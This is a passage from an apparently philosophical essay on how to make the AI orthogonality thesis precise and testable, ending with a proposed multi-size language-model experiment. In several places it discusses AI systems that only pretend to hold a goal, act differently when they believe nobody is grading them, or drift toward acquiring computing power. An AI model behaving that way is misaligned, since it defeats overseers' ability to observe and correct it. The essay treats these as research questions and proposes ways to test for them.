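Rudolf Carnap, another logical positivist, recommended a method called explication, which he described as turning a "more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For example, "warm" can be replaced with a temperature in degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, the new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful, and as simple as those aims allow.

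An exact definition of "goal" or "intelligence" is of little use here unless it is close to the ordinary meaning. If we define a thing's goal as any function that its behaviour maximizes, the definition is exact, but even a stone has a goal. Alexander and Hutter's measure of intelligence is also exact, but it gives a score of zero to a brilliant paperclip maximizer that ignores rewards.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, describes a test for whether people disagree about the world or only about a word. He starts with William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its right side, behind it and at its left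 side. People who agree on all this can disagree only about the words "go round".

Chalmers tests whether a dispute is purely verbal by banning the disputed word and any obvious synonyms. The two sides then look for a statement they still disagree about, and whose truth would settle at least part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute isn't purely verbal; otherwise, it probably is.

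The word "orthogonal" needs a definition too. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* reports that the most popular comments on two statistics threads explain it as "not correlated". That differs from both Bostrom's meaning and "independent". Suppose there are 300 AI systems, 100 each of low, medium and high ability, and that 90, 50 and 90 respectively have benign goals. Every combination exists, so each level of ability can go with either kind of goal. The correlation is zero, because the low and high groups cancel out. But goals and ability aren't independent, since a system of medium ability is much less likely to be benign than the others.

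If we ban the word, part of the argument between Yudkowsky and Belrose disappears. Belrose thinks a shortage of data makes some goals harder to train, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that any training method will make some preferences easier to instil than others. They still disagree about whether AI will probably have goals that people don't want. lumpenspace and the essay's critics can agree that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist, but still disagree about whether an AI that reflects and competes would keep such a goal.

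Chalmers's version with subscripts works better for "intelligent". Let "intelligent₁" mean instrumentally intelligent, and "intelligent₂" mean instrumentally intelligent and also good at judging which goals are worth having. A defender of the thesis says an intelligent₁ machine could want only paperclips, and a critic says no intelligent₂ machine would. They can both be right, so if that is all they disagree about, the dispute is verbal.

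Bentham's Bulldog also claims that a machine with enough intelligence₁ would acquire intelligence₂ and lose interest in paperclips. We can state this disagreement without either term by asking whether a machine that can build Dyson spheres could keep caring only about paperclips.

As Chalmers presents the test, someone still has to judge whether the remaining disagreement is itself verbal, and the answer may differ from one pair of opponents to another. Banning a word can also leave people unable to state a real disagreement, as it might if "good" were the only moral word in their language. Similarly, without the words "irrational", "ought" and "reason", Parfit might have no way to say what is wrong with his man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Bush might take that as a sign that the criticism is unintelligible, but a realist can reply that "reason" expresses a concept too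 basic to define. Chalmers thinks there are such concepts, though not many.

### Six details to specify

For a claim about arbitrary goals to be clear and testable, the person making it should specify:

1. **The kind of possibility.** "Could exist" might mean without contradiction, within the laws of physics, or by methods that engineers could use.
2. **A measure of intelligence that doesn't presuppose a goal.** One way is to test every agent on the same tasks and pay each in whatever it wants, so that all of them have a reason to try.
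3. **A rule for attributing goals, fixed in advance.** Otherwise an observer can wait to see what an agent does and then choose a goal that fits.
4. **The population of agents.** A probability means little until we know whether it is about all computable minds or the AIs that companies will release next year.
5. **The loss of efficiency allowed.** Yudkowsky's 5% is one answer.
6. **The result that would count against the claim.**

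People can evade the last requirement by making excuses afterwards. Popper distinguished good excuses from bad ones by whether they lead to new predictions. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet should be, and observers found Neptune in 1846. Popper thought Marxists, by contrast, explained away failed predictions without making new ones.

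Both sides of the debate about orthogonality could make the mistake of explaining away evidence against their view. If an AI gives up paperclips, a defender can say that it never really wanted them, and if it keeps wanting them, a critic can say that it isn't intelligent enough yet. The claim that an AI is only pretending to have a goal is easier to test if it comes with a prediction of what the AI will do when it believes that nobody is watching.

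The four versions of the thesis need different answers:

| What to specify | Weak form | Strong form | Independence reading | Likelihood reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of possibility | Logical or physical | Physical, if the claim is about real efficiency | None, since it is about frequencies | None, since it is about what people build |
| Measure of intelligence | A rough threshold | A scale fine enough to show the allowed loss | One scale for the whole population | A threshold for "advanced" |
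| Rule for attributing goals | Must recognize one clear case for each goal | Must separate wanting something from making it for pay | Must apply to every agent | Must separate wanted goals from unwanted ones |
| Population | All possible agents | All possible agents | A named group | Advanced AIs built in a stated period |
| Efficiency loss allowed | Any, if the agent is still above the threshold | A stated figure, such as 5% | Not relevant | Not relevant |
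| Result that counts against it | A proof or well-tested law that excludes an ordinary goal | An ordinary goal that costs every possible agent more than the allowed loss | A reliable difference in goals between levels of ability | Most of these AIs having goals that people accept |

For the independence reading, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* adds that motivations have no natural order. Anyone who claims that goals rise or fall with intelligence first has to choose a scale for ranking goals, such as friendliness to humans, and the result may depend on that scale.

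### What do agents with unlimited computing power confirm?

The formal models of agents meet several of these requirements, because each is an exact formula and the designer chooses the utility function, so the goal is known. They support the weak form of the thesis if "could exist" means "could exist without contradiction". They also refute the claim that every mind, however much computing power it has, must end up with the same goal.

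But an agent that checks every possible plan can't exist in the physical universe. Even 100 decisions with two options each give 2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^30 plans, and checking them all at a billion billion per second would take about 40,000 years. A real agent needs shortcuts, such as rules of thumb about which plans to ignore. Checking every plan takes about as much computation for one goal as for any other that is equally easy to score, but a shortcut may suit some goals better than others. We therefore can't use the formulas to judge the strong form's claim of efficiency.

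Arbital describes these agents as larger than their environments, so unlike every real agent, they also don't have to understand a world bigger than themselves. The models don't describe how to train a machine either.

An unfinished set of notes on Arbital comes closer to a testable claim by replacing "possible agents" with the methods people could feasibly use to develop AI. "Implementation dependence" is the claim that these methods are varied enough to produce some AIs with good values and some without. "Value loadability" is the claim that at least one method lets developers choose any goal. "Pragmatic inevitability" is the contrasting claim that almost all feasible methods lead to an AI that behaves as if it had one particular goal. Researchers can already look for evidence about all three.

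### Do the critics meet the same standard?

Bentham's Bulldog predicts what a mind ten million times smarter than von Neumann would do, but nobody has a scale for measuring such intelligence or could build such a mind to check. The prediction is therefore no easier to test than the weak form, though it isn't meaningless. Land claims that the only real purposes are self-preservation, acquiring resources and similar drives. Testing this would require a rule that could identify another purpose if one existed. Belrose's point about scarce data is easier to check, as long as she specifies the training method and the goals.

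lumpenspace does better than most. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists five observations that would count against the essay or make its conclusion less comforting:

- More and more capable models perfectly preserve their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world.
- Systems that modify themselves protect arbitrary goals they inherited, without drifting towards the general aim of having more options.
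- Agents that optimize for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments.
- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or AIs.
- One dominant AI locks in a thin goal before competition can have any effect.

The word "perfectly" makes the test too strict, because a machine that kept 99% of its devotion to paperclips would count against the essay's claim nearly as much. The observation about options is hard to interpret, since a paperclip maximizer would also want more options as a means of making paperclips. Researchers could distinguish a paperclip maximizer from a system that values options for their own sake by giving the system a known deadline. Just before the deadline, options are no longer useful for making paperclips, so a paperclip maximizer should spend everything it has on paperclips, while a system that values options for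 their own sake should keep its options open.

A dominant AI with a locked-in goal would come too late to be a useful test. lumpenspace says such an AI would make the view "much less comforting", not false. The contest between agents that optimize for intelligence and agents with narrow targets is the most practical of the five, but someone has to name the environments in advance. Otherwise, if the narrow agents win, people can say the environments weren't complex enough.

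One commenter on the essay thought one of its claims sounded right but had trouble making it concrete enough to bet on. Two people might bet on whether, "In at least eight of these ten simulated worlds, agents trained to value intelligence for its own sake will end up with more resources than equally large agents trained to value paperclips." They would have to specify the training method and give all the agents the same amount of computing power. Someone who refuses every bet of this kind may still be right, but it is hard to know what they expect to happen.

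### An experiment with several sizes and several goals

Researchers could test part of the strong form with existing language models. They could take four models of different sizes from one family, all trained on the same text, and place copies in a closed simulation of a small economy. They might use five goals: making paperclips, curing patients, sorting books by colour, arranging stones in spirals and acquiring computing power.

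For each goal and size, they would train two kinds of copy. A *hired* copy is rewarded for earning credits, which the simulation awards for different things at different times, including achieving the goal. A *devoted* copy is rewarded for achieving the goal, regardless of what earns credits at the time. With five repeats of each, the experiment needs 4 × 5 × 2 × 5 = 200 training runs. The repeats matter because Zhong found that identical models can turn out differently.

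Before training starts, the researchers would write down how they will decide what a copy wants. They could say, for example, that a copy has a goal if the goal predicts at least 90% of its choices in four new situations, and predicts them better than "get a high score" does:

- The simulation stops paying for the goal. A devoted copy should carry on, and a hired one should stop.
- A known deadline is close, so options and spare resources are about to become useless.
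- The simulation replaces familiar materials with new ones, so the copy has to work out what now counts as a paperclip.
- The copy sees convincing signs that nobody is grading it any more.

Experimenters would measure general ability on separate puzzles and reward each copy with whatever it pursues. Finally, they would compare how much devoted and hired copies achieve while the simulation rewards the goal.

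Suppose that runs of the same kind typically differ by about 10% in what they achieve. Comparing all 100 devoted runs with all 100 hired ones gives a standard error of 10% × √(2/100) ≈ 1.4%, small enough to detect an average loss of 5%. Comparing five runs with five, for one goal at one size, gives a standard error of about 6.3%, too large to detect the same loss reliably. Testing whether paperclips in particular cause a loss in the largest models would therefore take many more runs with that goal at that size.

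The possible results would support different people:

- If devoted copies do as well as hired ones for every goal and at every size, this supports the strong form for these goals and models. It also counts against lumpenspace's claim that thin goals are a burden, at least at these sizes.
- If some goals take much more training but work just as well afterwards, Belrose is right about creating such agents, and Arbital's claim about what can exist is unharmed.
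- If devoted copies fall further behind as the models get larger, and only for goals like paperclips, this is evidence against the strong form. The researchers should then try other training methods before blaming the goals.
- If larger models abandon their assigned goals for computing power, this favours Land and lumpenspace. If they all turn to curing patients, it might favour the moral realists, but the models might also have picked this up from human writing. Repeating the experiment with models trained on different text would help to separate these explanations.
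- If larger models drift towards many different goals, this fits Taylor's view that intelligence changes goals without making them all the same.
- If hardly any copies acquire their assigned goals, the training has failed, and the result says little about the thesis.

No result could refute the weak form, and a successful paperclip-making copy would confirm it only for one goal at a modest level of intelligence. A trend across four sizes would be better evidence about superintelligence than a result at one size, but the trend might not continue at larger sizes.

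This experiment also would not test the independence reading for ordinary AI systems, because the researchers give models of every size the same set of goals. To test that reading, they would have to train another group of models in the usual commercial way, without assigning goals, and see whether the models' goals vary with size. Testing the likelihood reading would require evidence about the systems that companies actually produce, because a laboratory can copy a company's training method more easily than its deadlines and competitive pressures.
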